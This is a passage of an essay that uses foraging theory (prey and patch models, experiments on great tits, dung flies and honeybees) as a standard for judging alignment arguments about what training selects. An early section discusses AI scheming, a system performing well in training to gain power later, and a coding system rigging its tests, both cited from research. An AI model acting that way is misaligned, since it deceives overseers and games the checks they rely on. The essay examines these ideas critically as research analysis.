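# Optimality Models in Behavioral Ecology as a Standard for Arguments About What AI Training Selects

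## What do optimality models and AI selection arguments claim?

An optimality model in behavioral ecology predicts what an animal will do by finding which of its available options scores highest on a stated quantity. For example, a model might assume that starlings collect food as fast as their circumstances allow, and predict how long a starling will search one lawn before it flies to the next. Ecologists have built such models since 1966. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems do what their developers intend, often reason similarly. They argue that because training rewards certain behavior, trained systems should have goals that produce it.

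### Fitness, and the parts of an optimality model

Individuals in a population differ, and some of their differences are inherited. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that lead individuals to leave more offspring become more common over generations. An individual's fitness is its expected reproductive success, roughly the average number of offspring that individuals with its traits would leave in its environment. Because fitness is an average, a bird killed by lightning before it breeds may still have had high fitness. Behavioral ecology studies how behavior contributes to fitness, for instance why a bird defends a territory of a certain size or why a crab eats some mussels and passes over others.

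Fitness is hard to measure directly. For example, it is hard to count the extra offspring a starling gains by leaving a lawn a minute sooner. Optimality models therefore use a quantity that is easier to measure. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, sorts the models' assumptions into three groups. Decision assumptions specify what the animal controls, called the decision variable. Currency assumptions specify what the animal's behavior maximizes in place of fitness, such as energy gained per second. Constraint assumptions cover everything that limits the animal's options or links a choice to its payoff.

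Picking blackberries is an everyday example. The decision variable is how long to stay at each bush, and the currency might be berries per hour over the whole afternoon, including walking time. The constraints include the time it takes to walk between bushes, being unable to pick while walking, and the slower yield from each bush once the easy berries are gone. The best time to leave a bush is somewhere between a few seconds after arriving, which leads to too much walking, and when the bush is bare, which takes too long because the last few berries are hard to reach. It is later when the bushes are farther apart.

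Choosing a different currency changes the prediction for the same lane. Someone who wants the most berries per scratch will take the outermost fruit and move on, however far away the next bush is. The prediction also depends on what the picker knows. A picker who cannot tell from the road which bushes are full has to spend time finding out, and may linger at a poor one. Ecologists therefore count limits on perception and information among the constraints. The basic foraging models that Stephens describes make the simplest possible assumption about information, which is that the forager is completely informed. Such a forager recognizes each type of food or feeding site when it meets one and knows what each will yield.

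Stephens describes two of these basic models. In the prey model, the animal decides which food items to attack when it meets them, and in the patch model, it decides how long to stay at each feeding site. Both use the same currency, the long-term average rate of net energy intake, and similar constraints. Stephens dislikes the field's common name, "optimal foraging", because people read it as a claim about the single best way to forage, which the theory doesn't make. The berry picker's best leaving time is best only for that lane, that walking speed and that measure of success.

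The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains that a modeler using an optimality model assumes that natural selection is the only important influence on a trait, within the stated constraints, and that the resulting trait maximizes individual fitness. Many biologists doubt that this holds for most traits. They can still use the models, partly because looking for good design first may be the quickest way to find out what shaped a trait, even if the search sometimes shows that selection had little to do with it. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) goes further and separates the method altogether from adaptationism, the family of views that gives natural selection the leading role in evolution. It argues that the models have central uses that do not depend on whether adaptationism is true.

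### The foraging models of 1966

Foraging theory began with two papers that the *American Naturalist* published back to back in 1966, one by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka and the other by J. M. Emlen. The papers differed in detail, but according to Schoener's *A Brief History of Optimal Foraging Ecology*, they were the first to propose that evolution has given animals a tendency to maximize net energy gained per unit of feeding time, and that this tendency explains which prey they choose. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* describes a shift from asking how animals look for and select food, as ecologists had long done, to asking how they should. Here "should" refers to whatever option scores best in the currency and has no moral content.

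Pianka (1988) recalled that foraging theory "literally did not exist in 1965." He had gone to work with MacArthur, who had just moved to Princeton and had hardly any colleagues there, and they spent the fall and winter discussing the costs and benefits of different ways of feeding. Pianka gave MacArthur nearly all the credit for their paper, and said his own main contribution was to propose and outline the table that summarized the results.

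MacArthur and Pianka argued that a predator gains by passing up a mediocre item only if it has a reasonably good chance of meeting something better in the time it would have spent catching and handling that item. That chance is higher when food is plentiful, so diets should narrow when food is plentiful and broaden when it is scarce. They also predicted that animals would use large patches of habitat in a more specialized way than small ones, because animals in large patches spend less travel time per item eaten.

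Predictions like these were also useful to ecologists who wanted to understand how species that live side by side divide up their food. If predators become less selective as prey becomes scarcer, two species with similar diets should overlap more in what they eat, and compete harder, when food is short. The models also gave the field something definite to test. Stephens, citing Schoener's history, notes that before the models, ecologists mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all. Pianka thought behavioral ecologists took up the theory because it brought rigor and testable predictions to a field that was otherwise "fairly subjective."

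### How training changes an AI system

Most current alignment arguments concern large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers usually train them in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm compares them with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds, to make the correct continuations more probable.

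Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader might be a program that runs tests on computer code, or a second AI system trained to imitate human judgments of quality. This process changes the system's policy, which is how it maps situations to actions. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible continuation of a text. Two systems can have the same policy in every situation that training covers and still produce their outputs through different internal computations.

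Carlsmith (2023) uses "reward" more loosely in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He means any feedback signal that training uses to update the system, so that his arguments also cover training other than reinforcement learning. In both usages, reward is an input to the training algorithm, and it can change a system's parameters without the system seeing it, wanting it or having any concept of it.

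"Fitness" has a different meaning when applied to AI. The fitness of a pattern inside an AI system is how strongly the pattern's own effects cause training to keep or strengthen it. This idea underlies the behavioral selection model, a framework for predicting AI motivations. Suppose a coding system has picked up two habits, rerunning its code before it submits an answer and adding cheerful comments, and the grader only runs tests. Rerunning the code catches errors and raises the reward, so training strengthens that habit. The comments don't affect the score, so if they become more common, something other than their own effects is responsible.

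### From what training rewards to what a system pursues

A selection argument starts from what a training process rewards and arrives at the goals or dispositions of the trained system. The one that alignment researchers discuss most concerns reward itself, and its barest form is short:

1. Training strengthens whatever in a system produces rewarded behavior.
2. Pursuing reward produces rewarded behavior.
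3. Therefore, training favors systems that pursue reward.

A system is reward-seeking if it chooses actions according to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many different training environments. They therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make systems more likely to discover and rely on it. For example, a trick for sorting lists earns reward only on sorting tasks, while working out what the grader will check can earn reward on any task that has a grader. The researchers add that systems that better understand their own situation should find the strategy more easily, even without more training.

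Both premises are plausible, at least for a system capable enough to form accurate beliefs about its grader. But many other things could replace "pursuing reward" in the second premise. Carlsmith imagines developers who reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that wants gold coins will do well. So will one that wants gold objects of any kind, provided that coins were the only gold objects in training, and one that wants reward and has worked out that coins bring it. The argument gives a reason to expect any of these three over a system that ignores coins, but no reason to expect one of them over the others. The three can behave quite differently later on. If gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, for example, the system that wants gold objects goes for the cupcakes. Højmark and colleagues also note that a system can consistently take highly rewarded actions without representing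 reward at all.

The ecological inference has the same outline. Natural selection favors fitness, and an animal that gains energy faster will usually survive and breed better, so animals should feed at the highest rate their constraints permit. Both arguments infer what the surviving variants are like from the criterion that selected them. That step always needs extra support, because selection can only act on variants that arise and cannot separate variants that score the same on the criterion. The alignment conclusion is also stronger than the ones ecologists usually draw, because saying that a system pursues reward is a claim about what goes on inside it. A foraging model predicts when the starling leaves the lawn, and a correct prediction is compatible with almost any account of what goes on in the starling's head.

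In both kinds of inference, it is also easy to work backward from an observation to an explanation based on selection that fits it. A bird that leaves a berry bush early might be avoiding hawks, and one that leaves late might stay because flying to the next bush takes too much energy. Either explanation might be right, but an observer who chose it after watching the bird cannot then cite the same behavior as evidence for it. Critics of evolutionary explanations have long called such accounts just-so stories.

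One can explain the behavior of trained AI systems in the same way. If a coding system rigs its tests, one can say that training rewarded passing tests and so produced a system that pursues passing grades. If it honestly reports that its code fails, one can say that graders rewarded honesty and so produced an honest system, or that the system seeks reward and believes the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system that follows the grader's judgment and one that follows the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. No amount of observation in those situations can distinguish the two.

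Selection arguments can easily be made both for and against expecting scheming, the subject of Carlsmith's report. He calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AI systems later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a very wide range of goals would give a system this reason to perform well, whereas the other goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. An argument against is that a schemer has to work out that behaving well now serves its long-term goal and keep checking for a chance to stop, and this extra reasoning may reduce its reward. Weighing these and other considerations, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a system that is somewhat better than human-level, goal-directed, aware of its situation and trained by standard methods. That is a reasonable way to report uncertainty,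 but we could still use one of the two arguments to explain the result whether or not a schemer appeared. Carlsmith recognizes the problem. In a footnote on the different things that "caring about reward" might mean, he urges researchers to leave "this sort of hazy speculation" and collect data on how systems trained to seek reward behave in new situations.

Unlike these stories, MacArthur and Pianka's diet model makes a prediction that could fail. If predators became choosier as food grew scarce, that would count against the model. It can make this prediction because it specifies in advance what the animal chooses, what counts as success and what constrains the animal. The bare argument about reward specifies much less. To make a comparable prediction, someone would have to say which other policies the system could have learned, how the grader scores them, and what the system can know about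 the grader. Can alignment researchers supply those assumptions before they look at the behavior, and test the resulting predictions as ecologists have tested theirs, or is training too unlike evolution for the comparison to help?

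## How does an optimality model turn assumptions into a testable prediction?

Ecologists have studied the prey model and the patch model more than any other foraging models, and both work the same way. A modeler writes the currency as a formula of measurable quantities, and the prediction is the value of the decision variable that maximizes the currency. Each assumption enters the formula at a definite point, so a wrong prediction means that at least one of a short list of assumptions is false for that animal.

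### The prey model

Consider a bird that meets two types of prey as it searches and has to decide each time whether to attack or keep looking. Stephens lists the model's assumptions:

- For each prey type, the forager controls the probability that it attacks an item of that type when it meets one. This is the decision variable.
- The currency is the long-term average rate of net energy intake.
- The forager cannot search while it is handling prey, which means catching, preparing and eating it.
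- It meets items one at a time and at random. Each type has its own average encounter rate, and the chance of meeting an item in the next second does not depend on how long ago the last one turned up.
- Every item of a given type has the same energy value and the same handling time.
- Passing up an item costs no time and no energy.
- The forager is completely informed, which here includes knowing the encounter rates, and it makes no use of anything it learns along the way.

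Three numbers describe each type. For type 1, e₁ is the energy in joules that an item yields, minus the energy spent handling it, h₁ is the handling time in seconds, and λ₁ (lambda) is the number of type 1 items the forager meets per second of searching. Type 2 has e₂, h₂ and λ₂. Ecologists call e/h, the energy per second of handling, a type's profitability. Type 1 is the more profitable of the two.

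Suppose the forager attacks only type 1 and searches for S seconds in all. It meets λ₁S items, which yield λ₁Se₁ joules and take λ₁Sh₁ seconds to handle. Its total time is searching time plus handling time, because it cannot do both at once. When we divide the energy by the total time, S cancels:

rate on type 1 alone = λ₁e₁ / (1 + λ₁h₁)

If the forager attacks both types, the same reasoning gives

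rate on both types = (λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂) / (1 + λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂)

Both formulas leave out the energy that searching itself burns, which would make them longer without changing the argument. The forager should take type 2 when the second rate is higher than the first. Cross-multiplying and removing the terms that appear on both sides leaves λ₂e₂(1 + λ₁h₁) > λ₂h₂λ₁e₁. Then λ₂ cancels as well, and the condition becomes

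e₂/h₂ > λ₁e₁ / (1 + λ₁h₁)

The left side is what the forager gains per second while it handles a type 2 item. The right side is what it would gain per second if it ignored the item and carried on hunting for type 1. (It should always take type 1, because no mixture of searching and handling can bring in energy faster than handling type 1 does.)

For example, suppose a type 1 item yields 10 joules and takes 5 seconds to handle, and a type 2 item yields 4 joules and takes 8 seconds. Their profitabilities are 2 and 0.5 joules per second. If the forager meets a type 1 item every 10 seconds of searching, λ₁ is 0.1, and hunting type 1 alone yields 1/1.5, or about 0.67 joules per second. This exceeds type 2's profitability of 0.5, so the forager should refuse type 2. In the 8 seconds it would spend getting 4 joules from a type 2 item, it would gain about 5.3 joules on average by continuing to hunt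 type 1. If type 1 becomes half as common, λ₁ is 0.05 and the rate on type 1 alone falls to 0.5/1.25, or 0.4 joules per second. The forager would then gain only 3.2 joules in those 8 seconds, so it should take type 2 whenever it meets one. The switch comes at one type 1 item per 15 seconds of searching.

One of the model's three predictions about diet is that foragers rank prey by profitability and add types to the diet in that order, whatever their size. An item with 12 joules that took 30 seconds to open would rank below type 2, despite having three times as much energy.

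Another prediction is that a forager takes either every item of a type that it meets or none, which Stephens calls the zero-one rule. Taking half of the type 2 items has the same effect on the rate as taking all of them in a place where they are half as common. If type 2 items lower the rate, taking half of them lowers it less than taking all of them, and taking none is better still.

The remaining, more surprising prediction is that whether the forager should take type 2 depends on how common type 1 is, but not on how common type 2 is. With λ₁ at 0.1, a forager that refuses type 2 gets 0.67 joules per second. If it accepts type 2 and meets one every 10 seconds of searching, it gets 0.61. If type 2 items are ten times as common, it gets 0.53. More type 2 items only pull its average closer to 0.5. Similarly, a blackberry picker who is right to pass over small hard berries should still pass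 over them when the bush is covered in them.

This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that refusing an item takes no time. Suppose the bird needs one second to identify and reject each type 2 item, and that it meets one for every second it searches. The rate on type 1 alone then drops from 0.67 to 0.4 joules per second, and the bird should eat the type 2 items after all, because they are common. The assumption that a forager cannot search while handling food is just as important. If the bird could keep searching while it ate, eating would take no time away from searching, and the bird would never have a reason to refuse food.

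To apply the model, an ecologist also has to decide what counts as a prey type. Stephens argues that this depends on what the forager can perceive. Two species that look the same to a bird can be a single type, while small and large caterpillars of one species may be two. He also notes that an animal both chooses which items to attack and can change which items it meets, by moving to another part of its habitat or just by looking up instead of down. The prey model covers only the choice of what to attack. Stomach contents reflect both kinds of choice, so they are a poor test of the model.

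### Great tits at a conveyor belt

*Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)* (Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues, 1977) tested the model on five captive great tits, small woodland songbirds, using a conveyor belt that let the experimenters control which prey each bird met and how often. The belt carried two types of prey, one profitable and one unprofitable, both made from mealworms. In an interview for *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977* (Sridhar, 2017), John Krebs described how the team ran the study. He had caught four of the birds in Wytham Woods and raised the fifth by hand. Jonathan Erichsen designed the belt, and Eric Charnov did the modeling. During a trial, one person restocked the food while another watched the bird on a video monitor.

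The model predicted that the birds would take both types of prey as long as profitable prey came by rarely. Once profitable prey came by more often than a critical rate, the birds should ignore the poorer type completely, however much of it was on the belt. The birds mostly behaved as predicted. When both types were scarce, they did not discriminate. When profitable prey became more frequent, Krebs and colleagues found that the birds passed over the poorer type regardless of how often it appeared.

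That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that birds eat more of whatever they encounter most, because they would then have taken more of the poorer type when the belt carried more of it. It also rules out a fixed preference, since the same birds accepted the poorer type when profitable prey was scarce. It does not show that the birds compute rates of energy intake. A bird that refused poor items for a short while after every good one would also become gradually choosier as good items became more frequent.

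The model predicts that a bird switches from taking every poor item to taking none in a single step, but the birds switched gradually. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling, or trying both types to keep track of how common and how profitable they were. Sampling makes sense for a real bird, but a bird in the model has no use for it because it already knows everything it could find out. This explanation, which came after the results were in, therefore requires dropping the assumption of complete information. Krebs and colleagues acknowledged in the 1977 paper that nobody could distinguish deliberate sampling from mistakes without a model that predicted how much a bird should sample. Krebs later told Sridhar that someone had since developed one.

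A model can also allow for mistakes. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, treated a great tit looking for camouflaged prey as facing a signal detection problem. A bird that attacks more readily has more false alarms, while one that attacks less readily misses more prey. The best attack probability can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how common the different prey are. When the researchers changed the mix of prey without warning, the birds adjusted in the predicted direction but too slowly. Their behavior best suited the average conditions over several hours, including part of the previous day. Stephens adds that even without camouflage, the zero-one rule fails once a model allows any variation in an animal's choices. The failure of the rule is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the birds maximize their rate of energy intake.

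Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the belt experiment with the two prey types in random order, as the model assumes. This kept the birds from predicting what would come next, which they might have been able to do in some earlier experiments. The researchers tested the birds at four encounter rates. In 95 percent of cases, the birds took the more profitable type when they met it, as predicted.

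The birds' treatment of the poorer type was less clear. The model predicted that they would attack every poor item when profitable prey came by less often than the critical rate, and in 77 percent of cases their behavior did not differ statistically from that. Above the critical rate, it predicted that they would attack none. In 67 percent of cases their behavior did differ from always attacking, but they never dropped the poorer type altogether. Both percentages are weaker support than they look, because failing to detect a difference from always attacking does not show that a bird always attacked, and a bird that skips some poor items has not stopped attacking them. The birds' behavior changed in the direction the model predicted, but by less than it predicted.

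Krebs told Sridhar that he had no reason to doubt the 1977 results, though Berec and colleagues had failed to fully replicate them and a 1981 paper had corrected the theory. He called the study a good example of how to link theory and experiment, but not a very sophisticated one by today's standards.

### The patch model

Charnov also developed the marginal value theorem, published in 1976, which is the standard account of when an animal should leave a feeding site. The decision variable is now the time the forager spends in each type of patch, while the currency and the assumption of complete information stay the same. The model assumes that the forager encounters patches one at a time and at random, and that it cannot search for new patches while feeding in one.

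The model adds a gain function, g(t), which gives the energy a forager has collected after t seconds in a patch. The function starts at zero and rises, but the rise eventually slows because the forager uses up the patch and each further item takes longer to find. Different types of patch can have different gain functions.

Start with the simplest case, in which all patches are alike and it takes T seconds on average to travel from one to the next. One full cycle lasts T + t seconds and yields g(t) joules, so

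rate = g(t) / (T + t)

To find the stay that makes this largest, we take the derivative with respect to t and set it to zero, which gives g′(t)(T + t) − g(t) = 0. Here g′(t) is the slope of the gain function, the rate at which the forager is collecting energy at that moment. Rearranging gives the leaving condition for the best stay, t*:

g′(t*) = g(t*) / (T + t*)

The forager's best time to leave is when its current rate of gain has fallen to its average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. Staying another second raises the average while the current rate is above it and lowers the average once the current rate is below it. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* describes the same solution graphically. On a plot of gain against time in the patch, a straight line runs from a point T seconds to the left of the origin and just touches the gain curve. The line touches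 the curve at the best leaving time, and its slope is the highest average rate the forager can achieve.

In one example patch, the gain after t seconds is 100t/(t + 10) joules. The forager gets half of the patch's 100 joules in the first 10 seconds and the rest more and more slowly. The slope of this curve is 1000/(t + 10)². Substituting both expressions into the leaving condition gives t² = 10T, so the best stay is the square root of ten times the travel time.

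| Travel time (s) | Best stay (s) | Energy per patch (J) | Average rate, and rate at leaving (J/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 2.50 |
| 40 | 20 | 67 | 1.11 |
| 160 | 40 | 80 | 0.40 |

The general prediction is that animals stay longer in each patch when patches are farther apart. This particular curve gives a much more precise prediction, that the stay doubles when travel time quadruples. An ecologist who has measured the gain curve can test it by timing travel and patch stays.

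The model also predicts that doubling the food in every patch would not change the best stay, because the current rate and the average rate would both double. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* likewise notes that in patches where the rate of reward decays exponentially, the best stay does not depend on the starting rate.

When rich and poor patches occur in the same habitat, the forager should leave any patch, rich or poor, when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole habitat. If travel takes 40 seconds and half of the patches are twice as rich as the others, the best stays are about 24 seconds in a rich patch and 14 in a poor one. At the end of each stay, the forager is gaining about 1.7 joules per second. The best stay in a poor patch was 20 seconds when all the patches were poor, so the presence of richer patches shortens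 it even though the poor patch itself is the same.

### Why the leaving condition is not a leaving rule

The theorem gives a mathematical property of the best stay, which is that the animal's rate of gain when it leaves equals the habitat average. Stephens warns against reading this as a description of what the animal does, as if it monitored its rate of gain, compared it with the average and left when the two were equal. Any rule that produces stays with that property does equally well.

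In the habitat of identical patches with 40 seconds of travel, a bird could leave after 20 seconds, after eating 67 joules of food, or when its intake fell to 1.1 joules per second. All three rules produce the same behavior there, so we could not tell from a correct prediction which one the bird uses. In other habitats, the rules produce different behavior. When half of the patches are twice as rich, a bird that always leaves after 20 seconds stays too briefly in good patches and too long in bad ones. Even so, it averages 1.67 joules per second, less than 2 percent below the best possible rate of 1.69, so natural selection might do little to replace this crude timer with a better rule.

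Many animals could not follow the condition literally. A starling digging for grubs gets nothing for several seconds and then a whole grub, so there is no smoothly falling rate for it to monitor. The gain function is an average over many visits to patches of the same type. The bird could also know the habitat average only from experience. Eliassen (2009) points out that models of this kind often do not explain how a forager could arrive at the optimal behavior, and that the marginal value theorem assumes the forager can assess its surroundings perfectly.

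Assuming that a forager is completely informed also rules out leaving a patch because poor results so far suggest it was never any good. Stephens contrasts this reason, which Oaten proposed in 1977, with the one in Charnov's model, where a forager leaves because the patch is getting worse. Someone who has caught nothing in an hour at an unfamiliar pond may leave for Oaten's reason, even though there are as many fish as when they arrived. Some animals probably leave for both reasons.

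### Dung fly copulation as a patch problem

The marginal value theorem applies to anything that gives diminishing returns. Geoff Parker began studying the yellow dung fly as a student in the 1960s, before the theorem existed, and the males' mating behavior later became a test of it. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) describes how males gather at fresh cattle dung and seize females as they arrive to lay their eggs. The pair copulates, usually in the grass nearby, and the male then stays on the female's back while she lays, fending off rivals. Nearly all the females already carry sperm from earlier matings. The longer a male copulates, the more of that sperm he displaces and the more eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less than the one before.

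In the patch model, a female is a patch and the currency is eggs fertilized per minute. Copulation time is time in the patch. Travel time is the time a male needs to find a female and guard her while she lays, since he cannot mate with another female during either.

Parker had to measure the gain curve without genetic tests, which did not yet exist for these flies. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, Parker (2021) recalls that he irradiated males with cobalt-60. Their sperm could still fertilize eggs, but those eggs did not hatch, so he could work out an irradiated male's share of the eggs from the proportion that failed to hatch. By interrupting matings at different times, he could measure how a male's share increased with the length of copulation. From field observations, he estimated that males in his population fertilized an average of 0.23 eggs per minute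 of reproductive activity. Under the marginal value theorem, a male should therefore stop copulating once another minute with the same female would gain him fewer than 0.23 eggs.

Parker's first model allowed for the fact that the best copulation duration for one male might depend on what other males do, which foraging models usually ignore. He looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no individual can improve on when everyone else is using it. To find it, he calculated how many eggs a male would gain by copulating for a different length of time from all the other males in a population. The observed duration fell within the predicted range. A later, simpler model assumed that other males' behavior made little difference and applied the marginal value theorem directly. It predicted 42 minutes, whereas male dung flies actually copulate for around 36. Simmons and colleagues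 report that putting other males' behavior back into the model made little difference to the prediction.

The predicted 42 minutes is about a sixth longer than the observed 36, and Parker says only that the observed duration was "in the general area predicted." That duration was already known when the prediction was calculated, so this was not a forecast in the ordinary sense. But the gain curve came from interrupted matings and the search and guarding times came from the field, which left little room to adjust the model to fit the known answer. The result also counts against a simpler account in which a male tries to fertilize as many of one female's eggs as he can. On the measured curve, such a male would keep mating well beyond 36 minutes, because his share of the eggs was still rising.

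The model doesn't explain why males stop early rather than late, but stopping early may reduce their average rate very little, because rates change slowly near their maximum. In the patch example with 40 seconds of travel, leaving after 17 seconds instead of 20 lowers the average rate by less than 1 percent. If the flies' curve is similarly flat near its peak, selection would be weak there, and a model with a slightly different currency could predict an equally plausible duration.

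A single average also leaves out the differences between males. *A Review of the Natural History and Laboratory Culture Methods* gives a range of 20 to 50 minutes for matings in the laboratory. Body size accounts for some of this, because small males copulate for longer than large ones. The theorem can explain why. Suppose that a male who copulates for t minutes fertilizes a share 1 − e^(−ct) of the eggs, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and c measures how fast he transfers sperm relative to what the female has stored. Putting this curve into the leaving condition gives

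e^(ct) − ct = 1 + cT

The best value of ct therefore depends only on cT. Large males transfer sperm faster, so c is higher, but they also spend less time finding and guarding females, partly because they win more fights over them, so T is lower. If these two effects roughly cancel, cT is about the same for males of all sizes, and so is ct. Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, report that ct is approximately constant, at about 2.2. At that value, the last male to mate fertilizes about 89 percent of the eggs whatever his size, though a small male takes longer to do so.

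This is a more demanding test than the average duration, because the model has to predict how durations vary. The test also exposed an error. The exponential curve assumes that incoming sperm directly pushes older sperm out of the female's storage organs, and it predicted considerably longer copulations than those observed for very small males. Researchers then examined tissue sections and tracked labeled sperm, and found that sperm first enters a separate chamber, and movements of the female's ducts then carry it into storage. When they simulated this indirect route with measured values, the predicted durations came close to the observed ones for males of every size. The correction changed a constraint, and it was supported by anatomical evidence that didn't depend on how long the flies copulate.

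Matings away from dung test the model much less strictly. In experiments, copulations last about 10 percent longer without dung present than with it. Simmons and colleagues explain that the model predicts shorter matings away from dung if each male meets virgin females equally often in both places, because those females are likely to mate again before they lay. It probably predicts longer matings if searching away from dung is a separate tactic that certain males use, since those males may need more time to find a female. Until someone establishes which is true of wild flies, either shorter or longer matings would fit the model.

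The effect of male size on copulation duration, by contrast, can distinguish between rival models. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents a model in which males optimize over a whole day. The best duration depends on how much sperm a male has left, how often he meets females and what time it is. These factors are all reasonable to include, but the model predicts that larger males copulate for longer, when in fact they copulate for less time.

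## How do ecologists find out what an animal is maximizing?

For any behavior, someone can invent a score that the behavior maximizes. Suppose a patch model predicts that a bird will leave a patch after 20 seconds, and the bird leaves after 40. Someone could then propose that the bird maximizes a score that is highest for stays of exactly 40 seconds, but they could have done the same if it had left after 10 or 90. Ecologists therefore first choose a currency, the quantity the animal is assumed to maximize, because they have some reason to think that animals that get more of it leave more offspring. They then compare the model's predictions with what animals do.

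*Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) contrasts this approach with descriptive models in psychology and economics, which infer what an individual values from its observed choices. The usual currency in foraging models is the long-term rate of net energy intake, because an animal that gains more energy has more for reproduction, and one that spends less time feeding has more time to breed and watch for predators. Dividing by total time also takes into account what the animal could have gained elsewhere, which ecologists call the principle of lost opportunity. This is why the bird in the prey example should refuse poor items when better prey is common.

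A currency inferred from an animal's choices can still be useful. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, note that researchers have fitted value functions to the choices of honeybees and monkeys and used those functions to predict choices in new situations. But they distinguish this kind of value, which economists call utility, from reproductive value, which is roughly the reproductive success an animal can expect from its present state onward. An animal that maximizes reproductive value will also look as if it maximizes some utility, but an animal can maximize a utility without maximizing reproductive value. For example, a moth that always flies to the brighter of two lamps has consistent preferences, but acting on them may kill it.

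Several currencies can be plausibly linked to fitness. To choose between them, an ecologist needs a situation in which they predict different behavior, but in many situations they predict the same behavior. For example, net rate is the energy an animal gains minus the energy it spends, divided by time. Efficiency is the same net gain divided by the energy spent. If an animal burns energy equally fast whatever it is doing, the energy it spends is proportional to time, so the same choice maximizes both. The two currencies can predict different behavior only when some activities burn energy faster than others.

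### Carrying food home

Flying uses much more energy than standing still, so birds and bees that carry food home are good subjects for comparing currencies. In 1984, Alex Kacelnik published a field experiment with wild starlings that were feeding nestlings. The parents collected mealworms from a feeder that made them wait longer for each successive worm, which let Kacelnik control the gain curve. He also varied the distance between the feeder and the nest. The birds took bigger loads when the feeder was farther away, and the marginal value theorem accurately predicted how average load changed with average travel time.

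That relationship alone is weak evidence about the currency, because a gross-rate maximizer, which ignores energy costs, would also take bigger loads on longer trips. The exact size of the loads is more informative. Bateson and Kacelnik write that the data favor net rate over both gross rate and efficiency when different parts of the foraging cycle use energy at different rates.

Research on honeybees led to a different answer. A worker carries nectar in her crop, an expandable pouch, and she often flies home before it is full, even from a source that never runs low. This is puzzling if she is maximizing her rate of delivery and carrying nectar takes no extra energy. Her intake isn't slowing down, so leaving early only means more journeys for the same amount of nectar. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, proposed that the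 weight of the nectar matters. Each load she adds increases the energy she uses on every later flight, including the hops between flowers.

The researchers trained 12 marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 meters from the hive. Each flower held one microliter of sugar solution, containing about 10 joules of energy, and the researchers refilled it after every visit. A sliding cover controlled how long a bee had to fly before she could land on the next flower. The average delay was different for each bee, ranging from about 4 to 50 seconds. Each bee made eight trips, and the researchers used the data from the last four.

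Schmid-Hempel and colleagues based their energy figures on published measurements of bees' metabolism. They assumed that a flying bee uses about 1 percent more energy for each milligram of nectar she carries, and that a bee on a flower or in the hive uses an eighth as much as an unloaded bee in flight. They calculated that, with 20 seconds of flying between flowers, a bee maximizing net rate should visit 55 flowers before returning to the hive, about enough to fill her crop, while a bee maximizing efficiency should return after 19.

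The bees behaved much more like efficiency maximizers than net-rate maximizers. When the researchers made a separate prediction for each bee from her own flight and handling times, the numbers of visits did not differ significantly from what efficiency predicted and were far below what net rate predicted. Doubling or halving the assumed metabolic rates did not reverse this result. The fit was still far from perfect, because the bees adjusted their loads in the right direction but by too little. The line fitted to the data gives about 15 visits where efficiency predicted 10, and about 35 where it predicted 40.

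To explain why selection would favor efficiency in a bee, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues point to evidence that a worker's ability to fly deteriorates with how much she has flown, not just with her age. If each worker can spend only a limited amount of energy on flight in her life, and the hive can raise only a limited number of workers in a season, then the hive collects the most nectar when its workers get as much as possible for each joule they spend. More generally, an animal gains the most in total by maximizing net energy per second if its foraging time is fixed, or net energy per joule spent if the energy it can spend is fixed. A starling with hungry nestlings and limited daylight may be closer to the first case, and a worker bee to the second.

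Researchers can check part of this explanation without looking at crop loads, by measuring whether hard-working bees wear out sooner. But the explanation came after the result. Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) acknowledge this in *Central-place foraging in honey bees* and say the argument would be stronger if the same model could predict what bees do under other conditions.

### When a wrong constraint looks like a different currency

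When an animal's behavior departs from a prediction, the animal may be maximizing something other than the proposed currency, or it may be maximizing that currency under constraints that the ecologist got wrong. The patch example from the previous section shows that both explanations can predict the same behavior.

In that example, a forager gained 100t/(t + 10) joules from t seconds in a patch, and travel between patches took 40 seconds. If the forager uses 0.4 joules per second while traveling and 0.1 while in a patch, one that maximizes gross rate ignores this energy use and still stays 20 seconds. One that maximizes net rate stays about 23 seconds, because traveling uses more energy per second than being in a patch, which makes it worth getting a little more from each patch before leaving.

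For a forager that maximizes energy gained per unit of energy spent, time matters only through what it costs. Each journey costs 16 joules, so

energy gained per joule spent = g(t) / (16 + 0.1t) = 10g(t) / (160 + t)

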